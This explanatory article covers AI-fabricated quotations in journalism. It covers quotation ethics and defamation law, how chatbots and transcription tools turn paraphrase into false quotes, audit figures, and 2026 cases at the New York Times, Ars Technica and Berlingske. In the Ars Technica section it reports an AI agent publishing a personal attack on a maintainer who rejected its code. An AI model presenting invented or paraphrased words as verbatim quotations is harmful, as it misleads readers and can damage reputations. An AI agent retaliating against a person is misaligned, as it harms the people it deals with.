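# False quotations in AI-assisted journalism: factual error or defamation?

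## What do quotation marks promise, and how does an error differ from defamation?

In a direct quotation, a writer puts words in quotation marks to present them as what another person said or wrote. Reporters misquoted people long before AI tools existed, but the tools have added a new way to do it. A reporter asks a chatbot what a politician said on some subject, the chatbot returns a sentence in quotation marks that the politician never said, and the newsroom publishes it. In February 2026 the technology news site Ars Technica retracted an article that, according to its *Editor’s Note* (2026), contained "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool". That spring the New York Times corrected a remark it had credited to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives. According to the paper's note, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, an AI tool had summarised Poilievre's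 views and rendered the summary as a quotation.

Both publications treated the episode as a failure of journalism. Whether either quotation was also defamatory, meaning roughly that it was false and damaged someone's reputation, is a separate question for different people to answer.

### What a reader takes from quotation marks

Readers know that a paraphrase reflects the writer's understanding of what someone said, and they can allow for that. They make no such allowance for a direct quotation. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson had sued over a magazine profile in which the journalist Janet Malcolm attributed to him long passages that did not appear on her tapes. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that quotation marks generally indicate a verbatim reproduction of the speaker's words. They lend authority to the statement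 and credibility to the author, and they let readers draw their own conclusions about the speaker instead of relying on the author's.

Kennedy added that a self-condemning quotation can do more damage than criticism from someone else. People rarely admit to crimes or arrogance without good reason, so readers tend to believe them when they do.

In practice, "verbatim" allows small changes, because interviewers work from notes, speech has no punctuation, and people ramble. The Canadian Journalism Foundation's *cleaning quotes* describes a strict rule at the Canadian Press, a news agency. Its staff correct obvious and embarrassing slips of grammar, drop the "ahs", routine vulgarities and meaningless repetitions, and otherwise leave quotations alone. The Online News Association's *Quotations*, an ethics guide for journalists, recommends the fewest possible changes, and suggests a paraphrase or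 a different quotation when the original needs heavy editing. The Supreme Court also expected only "nearly verbatim" reports from a work like Malcolm's.

Quotation marks do not always signal a person's exact words, or even real speech. Kennedy's opinion mentions a television reviewer who printed a hypothetical conversation that no reasonable reader would have taken for a real one. British headline writers use single quotation marks to signal a paraphrased allegation. The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), the regulator that many British newspapers and magazines have joined, accepts that the meaning of the marks varies with context, but it still ruled against the Daily Telegraph over a headline claiming that stress from a "gipsy camp" had driven a couple to a suicide pact. The Editors' Code of Practice Committee's *The Editors' Codebook* (2026) records that no witness at the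 inquest said anything to support the claim.

### Five ways a quotation can fail

Suppose a mayor tells a council meeting, "I don't want to close the pool, but unless the county finds the money we will have to shut it in March." A news report could get this wrong in five ways.

- An altered quotation starts from real words and changes some of them: "I don't mind closing the pool, but unless the county finds the money we will have to shut it in March."
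- A fabricated quotation has no original in anything the speaker said or wrote: "Swimming is a luxury this town can no longer afford."
- A misattributed quotation credits real words to the wrong person, occasion or source: the mayor's sentence, word for word, under the name of the county treasurer.
- A spliced quotation joins or cuts real words so that they read as one continuous statement: "I don't want the pool."
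- A quotation stripped of its context is accurate in every word and still misleads: "We will have to shut it in March", with no mention of the county's money.

The last two are easy to underrate because a checker who searches the transcript will find all the words there. One passage in the Masson case was cut this way. On the tape, Masson said the head of the Sigmund Freud Archives, which had just dismissed him, urged him to keep quiet about it. The man told him that silence was the honourable thing, that he would save face, and that he might even get his post back in a few years. "Well, he had the wrong man," Masson concluded. Malcolm left out the part about saving face and coming back, so in print Masson seems to be calling himself the wrong man for an honourable act. He argued that his retort had answered something quite different. The Online News Association gives a simpler example of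 lost context, in which a president says "I will go to war … but only if necessary" and a reporter prints only the first five words.

AI tools blur the line between a paraphrase and a fabricated quotation in a way that human note-taking seldom did. A chatbot's fair summary of a speech is a good paraphrase, but it becomes a fabricated quotation if it appears in quotation marks, because the speaker never said those words. "Fabricated" here describes the text and implies nothing about anyone's intentions, since the reporter may have believed the quotation was real.

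The journalist Steve Weinberg (1991) took a similarly broad view of accuracy when he wrote about the Masson ruling in *Supreme Court decides on the rules of the quotation game*. He included proper paraphrases and enough context, as well as correct facts and verbatim quotations, so by his standard a reporter can misrepresent a source without inventing anything.

### Language models and hallucination

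Chatbots are built on language models, which are AI systems that write text by predicting likely next words. A model learns to do this by reproducing the patterns in a very large collection of text. Its output is fluent and often right, but a sentence can closely fit the patterns of political speech even if no politician ever said it.

Hallucination usually means language model output that is stated as fact but has no basis in the model's sources. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe hallucinations as plausible falsehoods in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and their examples show why hallucinations are hard to spot. In May 2025, they asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different incorrect title in quotation marks, and all three titles were plausible for a computer science thesis.

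Researchers do not quite agree on what "hallucination" covers. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries might call that answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies factual question answering might not, because it is true. They propose stating, each time, what the output has to agree with.

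For quotations, the answer is fairly clearly the record of what the person said. Another of their examples comes close to the newsroom problem. An invented news article reports that a company missed its revenue forecast and that its chief executive blamed disrupted supply chains. In the model's summary, she praises the company's strong performance. That paraphrase is already false. If a reporter asked for a quotation and the tool presented the praise as her own words, the reporter's article would also contain a fabricated quotation. Even if the summary had been right about her views, the invented wording would still be a hallucination because it isn't in the record.

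### What makes a statement defamatory

A factual error is a published statement that is untrue, whether or not it harms anyone. Defamation is much narrower. Lawyers call it libel when written and slander when spoken, and American guides list its elements slightly differently. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Fact-Checker Legal Guide* (2019) lists six, while the Student Press Law Center's *Four elements of libel law* (2001) includes falsity in the definition and lists four. For most purposes, the following five are enough.

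1. A false statement of fact: the words must assert something untrue, which excludes true statements and also opinions that imply no false fact.
2. About an identifiable person: readers must be able to tell that the statement refers to the person who is suing, even if it does not name them.
3. Published to others: the statement must reach at least one person besides the one it concerns.
4. Harmful to reputation: it must lower the person in the esteem of the community, expose them to hatred, ridicule or contempt, or injure them in their occupation.
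5. Made with the required fault: the publisher must have fallen short of a standard of care or honesty that the law sets, and the standard depends on who is suing.

A claimant has to establish all of them. If one is missing, the claim fails, however bad the journalism was.

Quotations complicate the first element because they contain two statements, the one in the quoted words and the claim that this person said them. Kennedy's opinion separates the two. A fabricated quotation in which an official admits to a conviction for a serious crime does harm because the conviction never happened. But a fabricated quotation can also do harm merely by showing the speaker in a bad light. Kennedy's example was John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a reporter had made that up, Lennon might have had a claim under California law because he never said it, regardless of how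 popular the Beatles were.

The second element can produce two claimants. If a chatbot invents a sentence in which the mayor calls a building contractor a thief, the quotation makes the contractor look like a criminal and may also make the mayor look reckless. Even an accurate quotation, which does not wrong the speaker, may defame the person the speaker was talking about. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press warns that a news organisation can be liable for repeating somebody else's libel, even as a quotation in a news article.

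A defamation claim in the United States requires proof that the publisher was at fault. A private individual must show at least negligence, the failure to take the care a reasonable publisher would have taken. Public officials and public figures must show "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, actual malice does not require spite, and neither standard requires a plan to deceive. A publisher can be negligent while sincerely believing what it prints.

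### How the categories cross

Accuracy and harm vary independently. The table takes the invented mayor as the person quoted and as the possible claimant.

| | Harmless to her reputation | Harmful to her reputation |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | She thanked the pool's volunteers, and the paper quotes her correctly. Neither an error nor defamation. | She admitted on tape that she took money from a contractor, and the paper quotes her correctly. Damaging, but not defamation. |
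| **Inaccurate** | The paper prints warm thanks to the volunteers that she never spoke. A factual error only. | The paper prints an admission of bribery that she never made. A factual error, and defamation if the other elements are present. |

The top right box follows from the rule that truth is generally a complete defence to libel, so the law mostly does not help people who sometimes feel defamed by their own words. A well-meant AI summary is likely to fall in the bottom left box if it turns a politician's known views into a tidy sentence in quotation marks. The quotation is false, but the politician's reputation is largely unchanged.

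Editors and judges draw the boundary between the rows differently. An editor considers a quotation with one wrong word inaccurate. Courts apply the rule of substantial truth, which means that small inaccuracies do not make a statement false if its gist is true. For altered quotations, American courts ask whether the change materially altered the meaning. Even a word-for-word quotation can belong in the lower row if, without its context, it conveys something wrong to the reader.

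Even the bottom right box does not settle a case. The Free Speech Center's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine (1991)* reports that, after the Supreme Court let Masson's claim go ahead, the jury at the second of two trials found that some of the statements were false and that one was defamatory. The jury also found that Malcolm had not written them with the recklessness that the law required, so Masson lost.

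### Who decides

Editors and press councils judge errors, and courts judge defamation. IPSO applies the Editors' Code, whose first clause requires newspapers to "take care not to publish inaccurate, misleading or distorted information" and to correct any significant inaccuracy promptly and prominently. The clause does not mention reputation. An inaccuracy's significance depends on how far it changes the story, as shown by two rulings in the Editors' Code of Practice Committee's handbook, neither of which involved anyone's reputation. The Daily Express illustrated a report on shotgun certificates for children with a picture of a child reaching for a handgun. IPSO found this significant because it suggested that the police were licensing handguns to children. When the paper's website put a picture of illegal machine guns on a story about firearms law, IPSO accepted it because the picture was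 there only to show that the article was about guns.

The two systems also differ in who can complain. According to Shah's *A question of accuracy*, anyone can complain to IPSO about an article they believe is inaccurate. Only the person a statement is about can sue for libel. If a British newspaper printed the mayor's invented thanks to the volunteers, any reader who had attended the council meeting could report it to IPSO, but the mayor would have no libel claim.

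## How do AI tools turn a summary into a quotation, and how often?

A language model asked for a quotation usually predicts it word by word, as it does all its text, instead of copying it unchanged from a source. If the speaker's real words are in the text it was given, the model is much more likely to reproduce them, but it can still change them. It also predicts the quotation marks, putting them where similar text usually has them, so they don't guarantee that the words between them match what the speaker said.

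### From paraphrase to quotation

Take the mayor and the pool again. A reporter pastes the transcript of a long council meeting into a chatbot and asks for a summary with key quotes. The answer might take shape like this:

1. The model writes a sentence of summary: the mayor warned that the pool would close in March unless the county paid.
2. News stories often follow such a sentence with a quotation, so an opening quotation mark and some words in the first person become likely.
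3. The mayor's real sentence is one likely continuation. A tidier sentence making the same point is another, and the summary has just made it likelier, because the model now continues from its own summary as well as from the transcript.
4. The tidier sentence wins: "Without county funding, we will be forced to close the pool in March."

Grammatically, the step from "the mayor warned that the pool would close" to "we will be forced to close the pool" is tiny.

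For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from the BBC and other member organisations graded chatbots' answers about the news. The BBC asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. Under the heading "Key Quotes", the answer quoted the union leader Sharon Graham as saying that her members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions", which could reach £8,000, "without any compensation". In the BBC article linked beside the quotation, she said they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts" of that size "with no mitigation". Perplexity had replaced nearly every phrase with a synonym.

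AI tools can also turn someone else's summary into a quotation. ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had called American tariffs a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and Radio-Canada's evaluator thought the chatbot's mistake probably came from those reports.

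Words from the user's own request can also end up in a quotation. *RA-MTR* (2025), a paper on finding apt quotations in long documents, describes a test in which several models had to extract a quotation from a page of old verse to suit a piece of modern prose. The verse had "Sweet dews", but Llama-3-8b, a small model from Meta, returned a quotation containing "Sweet dewdrops", a phrase from the prose. A reporter who asks what a minister said about a "botched rollout" could similarly get that phrase back as the minister's own words.

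### When the source is missing

Sometimes the tool does not have the source because the website blocks its crawler, the article is behind a paywall, or the link is dead. The request still contains a name, a topic and perhaps a headline, which is enough for the tool to generate a plausible quotation.

Long documents can cause the same problem less visibly. A model can work on only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. When a conversation outgrows the window, some tools drop the earliest part and others replace it with a summary. A reporter who uploaded an interview an hour ago and now asks for exact quotes may be asking a model that has only a summary of it.

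Models retain some text from their training, occasionally word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Llama 1 30B, an early Meta model, could complete F. Scott Fitzgerald's sentence about the "careless people" Tom and Daisy exactly. For one passage in Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) puts the probability that Llama 2 70B would produce the exact text below one in a thousand, but the probability of a version within five small edits at about 41%. Both novels are well known and have many copies online, so a model has much more text to learn from than it does for a councillor's remark that appeared once in a local paper.

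A tool without the source could decline to answer, but this has become rare. In the EBU study, the chatbots refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or about 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's earlier test. To explain this, the EBU report cites Kalai and colleagues, whose dissertation-title test appeared in the previous section. They argue that developers train and grade models in ways that reward guessing. If a right answer earns a point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model that always guesses will score higher than one that sometimes admits it doesn't know. A newsroom would want a false quotation to score worse than a missing one, because it may lead to a published correction, while a reporter can spend some time finding a quotation that is missing.

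### Speech recognition and translation

A reporter who never asks a chatbot for a quotation can still get a false one from a transcription tool. Many modern speech recognition systems generate text word by word, using the recording as a guide. When the recording has a long pause or noise, they can fill the gap with plausible words that nobody said.

*Careless Whisper* (2024), by Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, tested OpenAI's speech recognition system, Whisper, on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcribed segments contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The team classed 38% of these inventions as harmful, for example because they added violence. In one case, a speaker described a boy and an umbrella, but the transcript included someone killing people with a "terror knife". Inventions were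 more common for speakers with aphasia, whose recordings had longer pauses.

The team ran those tests in 2023, and OpenAI has released newer transcription models since, so 1% is not an estimate for current tools. The figure is also per audio segment, and segments are short, so a long interview has many chances to go wrong. An editor would usually check a reporter's quote against the transcript, so if the transcript already contains the invented words, the quote will match.

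Translation changes every word of a quotation. That is normal in foreign reporting, where readers understand that a French minister did not speak English, but the translator's choices still end up inside the quotation marks. In one example from the EBU report, Gemini, Google's chatbot, quoted a satirical Radio France segment about Elon Musk's raised arm, but changed the tense and added "non, non" at the end. The EBU's English text translates the French phrase at issue, "coucou nazi" (*coucou* is a casual greeting), as "Nazi hello" on one page and "Nazi salute" on the next. The difference matters because Gemini had been asked whether Musk gave a Nazi salute.

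### Copying instead of generating

Software can avoid altering quotations altogether by copying them instead of generating them word by word. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes such a system for answering questions about research papers. It searches a stored collection for relevant passages and identifies the spans that best answer the question. The answer consists of those spans, copied unchanged from the stored text, so the model chooses only where each quotation starts and ends.

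Many chatbots do only the first half of this. They search the web or a set of documents, put what they find into the context window, and then generate an answer, a method usually called retrieval-augmented generation. Having the real words in the context window makes a correct quotation more likely, but the chatbot can still change them, as the Birmingham example shows.

Exact extraction can still produce misleading or false quotations. A system that only copies text can quote "We will have to shut it in March" and leave out the part about the county's money. It will also reproduce an error in a stored transcript or an earlier newspaper's misquotation.

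### How often chatbots got quotations wrong in 2025

The first widely reported figure came from the BBC in February 2025. According to Nieman Lab, the BBC gave ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website, asked them questions about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists with expertise in each topic reviewed the answers. Of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% differed from the original or did not appear in the article. Lack of access probably does not explain these errors, since the BBC had opened its site for the test.

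The EBU and the BBC then repeated the exercise on a larger scale. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of the same four assistants the same 30 questions, in 14 languages. Journalists graded 2,709 answers, of which 1,053 contained at least one direct quotation. The EBU reports that 12% of those 1,053 had significant problems with quotation accuracy. The rate was highest for Gemini, at 20% of 290 answers, and lowest for Copilot, at 4% of 190. From these figures, the combined rate for ChatGPT and Perplexity works out to roughly 10%.

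The BBC's 13% and the EBU's 12% are not directly comparable. The BBC figure is the share of quotations that were altered or missing. The EBU counted answers, some of which contained several quotations, and included only quotation problems that journalists rated as significant. If the average answer had three quotations and errors were independent, a 12% rate per answer would mean only about 4% per quotation. The assistants may therefore have improved, or the graders may have let small changes pass. In the BBC's part of the later study, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%.

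The EBU's examples cover most of the ways a quotation can fail:

- Fabricated: Gemini told the German broadcaster ZDF that people describe Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU". The phrase does not appear in the source it cited.
- Altered: Perplexity gave ZDF a sentence on Turkey ending "EU membership criteria remain unmet". In the original, the European Parliament said that the criteria "are not up for negotiation". A statement of principle had become a finding against Turkey.
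- Misattributed: ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair". The words were real, but they belonged to his economy minister, and the cited article said so.

The broadcasters do not appear to have published a 2026 round, so these rates describe free chatbots of mid-2025.

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) reported a separate test of misattribution by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers copied one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers. They gave every excerpt to eight AI search tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

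The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries. Perplexity's free version was wrong 37% of the time and Grok 3 was wrong 94% of the time. DeepSeek's tool credited the excerpt to the wrong source in 115 of its 200 answers. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 answers and never declined a query. Copilot, by contrast, declined more queries than it answered. ChatGPT was also partly or wholly wrong 153 times in an earlier Tow Center test of that chatbot alone, also published in the Columbia Journalism Review, and stated only seven times that it could not answer accurately.

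The 60% figure is relevant to a reporter who pastes a quotation into a chatbot and asks where it came from. The researchers supplied real words, so the figure is not a rate of invented quotations, although people sometimes cite it as one. The researchers ran each query only once and acknowledge that the same prompt might well produce a different answer on another day.

### What newer models do with the text in front of them

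Models have improved a lot since then, and the most detailed recent test of exact quoting comes from medicine. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 invented clinical questions and gave them relevant sections of four medical guidelines. They told each model to support every clinical claim with a short quotation copied exactly from the guidelines. A program then checked the quotations against the source, allowing for formatting differences and an ellipsis in the middle. A separate language model judged whether the quotations supported the claims.

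Eleven of the 14 models attached an exact quotation to more than 90% of their claims. The other three, all small and cheap, did much worse. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims that exact quotations fully support |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% |
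| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% |

The first column gives results for models that had the source text and were asked for exact wording. Every quotation from Claude Opus 5, a large model, passed the check, compared with 69% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company. A reporter using a chatbot may not know which size of model it runs on.

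The failures in the second column are more worrying. In most of them, the quotation supported only part of the claim. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better passages, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that were fully supported rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. The evidence was mostly there, but the model had quoted too little of it. In a news story, this would look like a paraphrase that is only partly supported by the real quotation beside it.

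Results are less reassuring for transcripts of speech, which are closer to a reporter's material. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) reports a test in which models read ten interview transcripts and listed parents' concerns, each with a supporting quotation. Only 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotations matched the transcript exactly, and 59.4% matched when punctuation was ignored. For Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the figures were 40.6% and 59.4%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 95.0% on the same task.

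GPT-5.4 was nearly perfect in one test and wrong about half the time in another. The first test counts claims and the second counts quotations, but that difference can't account for a gap this wide. The instructions probably matter a good deal. The medical prompt required exact copying, while the interview prompt called for concerns in the parents' own words without specifying that the quotations had to be exact. Speech is also messier than a printed guideline, which makes tidying more likely. With ten transcripts in one language, it is hard to say how much each factor contributed. Training can also help: a smaller model quoted exactly 25.0% of the time before further training on examples with exact quotations, and 81.0% afterward.

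### What reaches print

All of these studies measure what tools produce. A reporter may catch a false quotation before publication or never use it, so the studies do not show how often newspapers publish one. Lists of known cases do not give that rate either. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, keeps a tally of AI mistakes for the trade publication Press Gazette, but nobody knows how many AI-assisted stories ran without a mistake, or with one that no reader noticed.

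The closest thing to a measurement of published journalism is an audit from the University of Maryland and its partners, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, to check about 186,000 articles that 1,528 American newspapers had put online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing.

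The researchers then manually fact-checked 100 articles from the AI-generated group and 100 from the human-written group. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41% of the AI-generated articles and 5% of the human-written ones. Typical errors included fabricated quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates, but the researchers do not give a separate rate for quotations. The share of the 100 AI-generated articles in which they identified a fabricated quotation is therefore at most 41%, and may be far lower.

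One of the researchers' examples closely fits the mechanism. Most of the quotations in a Suncoast News report on a Board of Commissioners meeting did not appear in the meeting's transcript, but paraphrased or resembled what people had said. The researchers stress that a detector's label does not prove how an article was written, and they draw no conclusions about individual journalists.

The gap between 41% and 5% probably overstates AI's effect on accuracy. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. Small papers also tend to have fewer editors, so some of the extra errors might have appeared without any AI. Separating the effect of AI from the effect of having fewer editors would require comparing flagged and unflagged articles from the same newsrooms.

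Russell and colleagues also ran the longer quotations through the detector separately. Among articles flagged for AI use that had a quotation of more than 50 words, 76.1% contained at least one that looked human-written, which suggests that many reporters feed real material to the tools. The Calexico Chronicle, by contrast, ran a human-written article with a quotation that looked AI-generated, and the researchers thought the source had probably supplied it that way. A detector can't show that a quotation is false, only that it sounds like AI. If a school official's office drafts a statement with a chatbot and the official issues it, a newspaper that prints it word for word has quoted the official accurately.

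Misquotation was common before AI tools. In *Between Quotation Marks* (1989), the linguist Adrienne Lehrer compared newspaper quotations with recordings and found that they often departed from the exact words but seldom conflicted with what the speaker meant. For *Accuracy Matters* (2005), Scott Maier asked people who had been sources for local stories in 14 American newspapers to check those stories, and they reported errors in 61% of them. That figure covers errors of every kind, including matters of emphasis, and relies on the sources' own judgement. It therefore can't serve as a baseline for the Maryland audit's 5%, which came from outside checkers looking for factual errors. No study yet seems to have compared quotations with recordings across newsrooms that do and don't use AI. That comparison would be needed to tell whether the tools have made published quotations less accurate overall.

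### Five quotations in one story

Even a modest error rate per quotation adds up over an article. Suppose each quotation from a tool has a 10% chance of being wrong, the errors are independent, and nobody checks. Each quotation then has a 90% chance of being right, and the chance that all five in a story are right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

That leaves a 41% chance of at least one false quotation. The chance would be about 50% at the 13% rate that the BBC measured in early 2025, and about 5% at a rate of 1%.

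The assumption that errors are independent is weak, because the accuracy of all five quotations may depend on whether the tool had the right text. If it could not open the source, it may have invented all of them. Perplexity's answer about the Birmingham strike contained three false quotations. If errors always occurred together, the chance that a story has any false quotation would fall to 10%, but every affected story would have five. The average would still be one false quotation for every two stories.

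## What happened in the documented cases?

In the first half of 2026, the New York Times, Ars Technica and the Danish newspaper Berlingske had to explain false quotations that had come from AI tools. Each gave a partial account of what had gone wrong, and other journalists reported much of the rest.

### The New York Times and Pierre Poilievre

On 14 April 2026, the Times published an article by Matina Stevis-Gridneff, the paper's Canada bureau chief, about Prime Minister Mark Carney securing a majority in Canada's Parliament. Carney's Liberals had won three special elections the day before and had recruited five opposition members in the preceding months, four of them from Poilievre's Conservatives.

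The article quoted Poilievre, supposedly from a speech in March, as calling the defectors "turncoats" and saying that, if they had any integrity, they should "resign their seats tonight and run in a by-election tomorrow". Cyca (2026) reports the wording in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, an article for the Canadian magazine The Walrus.

The next day, a reader named Iris replied to Stevis-Gridneff's post about the article on the social network Bluesky, saying she had looked up Poilievre's March speeches and couldn't find the quoted remark. The Times corrected the article on 1 May, 17 days after publication. A spokesperson told Cyca that the correction was delayed because the reporter didn't use Bluesky regularly.

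According to the spokesperson, the reporter had asked the tool to find Poilievre's most recent public remarks, and it returned links to a video of a speech along with what looked like transcribed quotations from it. The supposed transcript was a summary. The Times would not say which tool she had used.

On this account, the reporter could have checked the quotation by playing the video that the tool had linked to. The link may have made the quotation seem more reliable than it was. Perplexity's altered quotations about the Birmingham strike also appeared beside a link to the article containing the real ones.

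The corrected article quotes a speech from April, so the original date was also wrong. In that speech, Poilievre said his personal opinion was that, when members break their word to voters and switch parties, "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out". According to the editors' note that Willison reproduced, Poilievre did not call party-switchers "turncoats" in the speech.

The two versions differ in substance as well as tone. In the invented one, Poilievre tells the defectors to give up their seats immediately and face the voters, while in the real one he proposes giving voters the power to remove them. The Times called the false quotation a summary of his views, and he may have demanded immediate by-elections on some other occasion. But anyone who took the printed words as a report of that speech would have misunderstood what he proposed in it.

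The Times also printed the quotation on page A7, according to the blog post *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, so it reached readers whom an online correction could not. But *Carney seals a majority and remakes Canada’s Liberal Party* (Stevis-Gridneff, 2026), which the San Juan Daily Star in Puerto Rico ran on 16 April, does not contain the quotation.

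The Times kept the article online with the real quotation and a note at the bottom saying that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned. Stevis-Gridneff told Cyca that she was not at liberty to discuss the incident. The spokesperson did not answer when Cyca asked whether the paper allows AI-generated text in articles if someone has checked it for errors. Cyca thought the paper had played down the incident. She pointed out that its published policy already required any newsroom use of generative AI to start from information journalists had vetted.

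### Ars Technica and Scott Shambaugh

The Ars Technica case began in February 2026, when Scott Shambaugh turned down a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts in the programming language Python. He had identified the account as an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. A post on the agent's website then attacked him by name and accused him of "gatekeeping". Shambaugh wrote about this on his blog, and the story spread.

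On Friday 13 February, Ars Technica published an article about it by Benj Edwards, its senior AI reporter, and Kyle Orland, its senior gaming editor. The article cited Shambaugh's blog, but the quotations it took from the blog did not appear there. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* gives one example, in which Shambaugh supposedly predicted that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace".

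Shambaugh noticed the problem himself. In a follow-up post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he wrote that Ars Technica had never contacted him and that the quotations "were not written by me, never existed". He reproduced another of them, in which he appeared to warn that AI agents can write personalised stories about people and publish them at scale, and that even inaccurate content "can become part of a persistent public record". He pointed out that this had now happened to him, in a major news outlet.

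Sources disagree about when the article came down. TheWrap dates the removal to Sunday 15 February, but 404 Media reported that Ars Technica had pulled the article within hours on the Friday. Friday is more likely, because a reader commenting on Shambaugh's blog copied a message from that afternoon in which an Ars Technica staff member said the site had pulled the story and was investigating. The formal retraction followed in the editor's note on Sunday.

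How the false quotations got into the article is a more interesting disagreement. Shambaugh had set up his blog to block AI tools from reading it. He guessed that somebody had asked a chatbot to fetch quotations from the page, and that the chatbot had made some up when it couldn't open it. Edwards gave a different account on Bluesky, which TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) describes in some detail:

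1. Edwards was in bed with COVID and a fever. He tried an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to pull "relevant verbatim source material" from Shambaugh's post.
2. The tool would not process the post. Edwards put this down to its content policy, because the post discussed harassment.
3. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why.
4. During that exchange he "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words", and he did not compare it with the blog before using it.

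Edwards's account deserves more weight because he was there and Shambaugh was guessing, although Edwards had an obvious interest in how it sounded. If he is right, the chatbot had the whole post and wasn't making up for a missing source, yet its paraphrase still ended up in quotation marks. The printed sentences fit either account. They are general remarks on a topic Shambaugh had certainly written about, so they could be a loose paraphrase of his post or something a model produced from a headline.

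Edwards was right to ask the first tool for exact extracts. When it failed, he asked ChatGPT why. At some point in this process, text he had not obtained as a verbatim extract replaced the extracts he wanted. His experience with the subject did not prevent this, and he remarked on the irony of an AI reporter falling for an AI hallucination.

Ars Technica's editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, said in the editor's note that the site had apologised to Shambaugh and that a review of recent work had found no further problems. Edwards took full responsibility, said that Orland had played no part in the error, and insisted that the two of them had written the article's text themselves. On 27 February the site's creative director, Aurich Lawson, told readers that the review was complete and that the site would publish a guide to its use of AI. A day later, Edwards's author page described him in the past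 tense. Dupré confirmed that Ars Technica had dismissed Edwards in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, written for the technology site Futurism.

### Berlingske and the drinking water experts

Berlingske's article combined several kinds of failure. In May 2026, the Danish Economic Council published a report that dealt with protecting drinking water. Berlingske wrote about whether banning pesticide spraying or cleaning the water afterwards would make more economic sense. The article contained a faulty quotation from the report and comments from three experts.

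*Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026), an agency story published by B.T., gives both versions of the quotation from the report. In the printed version, water treatment would have to become very cheap before it was preferable to a ban. The real sentence makes the same point in nearly the same words, but it includes a phrase meaning "despite uncertainty in both estimates", which Berlingske's version left out without marking the cut.

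That makes it a fairly mild case of a spliced quotation. The economists did reach that conclusion, but they had qualified it, and the newspaper made them sound more certain than they were.

The experts were a much bigger problem. The article quoted Professor Lars Mogensen of Aarhus University and Professors Anne Kjær Nielsen and Hans Estrup Andersen of the Technical University of Denmark. A journalist at Information, another Danish newspaper, could not find the first two. A researcher called Hans Estrup Andersen did exist, but he worked at Aalborg University and had never spoken to Berlingske. It isn't clear whether the AI tool reproduced his name from existing text or generated it by chance.

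Information's journalist contacted Berlingske, which corrected the article and sent its own journalist home. According to *Berlingske-journalist suspendert etter funn av oppdiktede sitater*, Aarli-Grøndalen's (2026) report for a Norwegian trade publication, editor-in-chief Tom Jensen said the Berlingske journalist had used one of the paper's internal AI tools against its guidelines. Jensen said Berlingske did not let AI write its articles and required a journalist to work through whatever the tools produced. He also said it would be self-deception to deny that the case weakened the paper's reputation.

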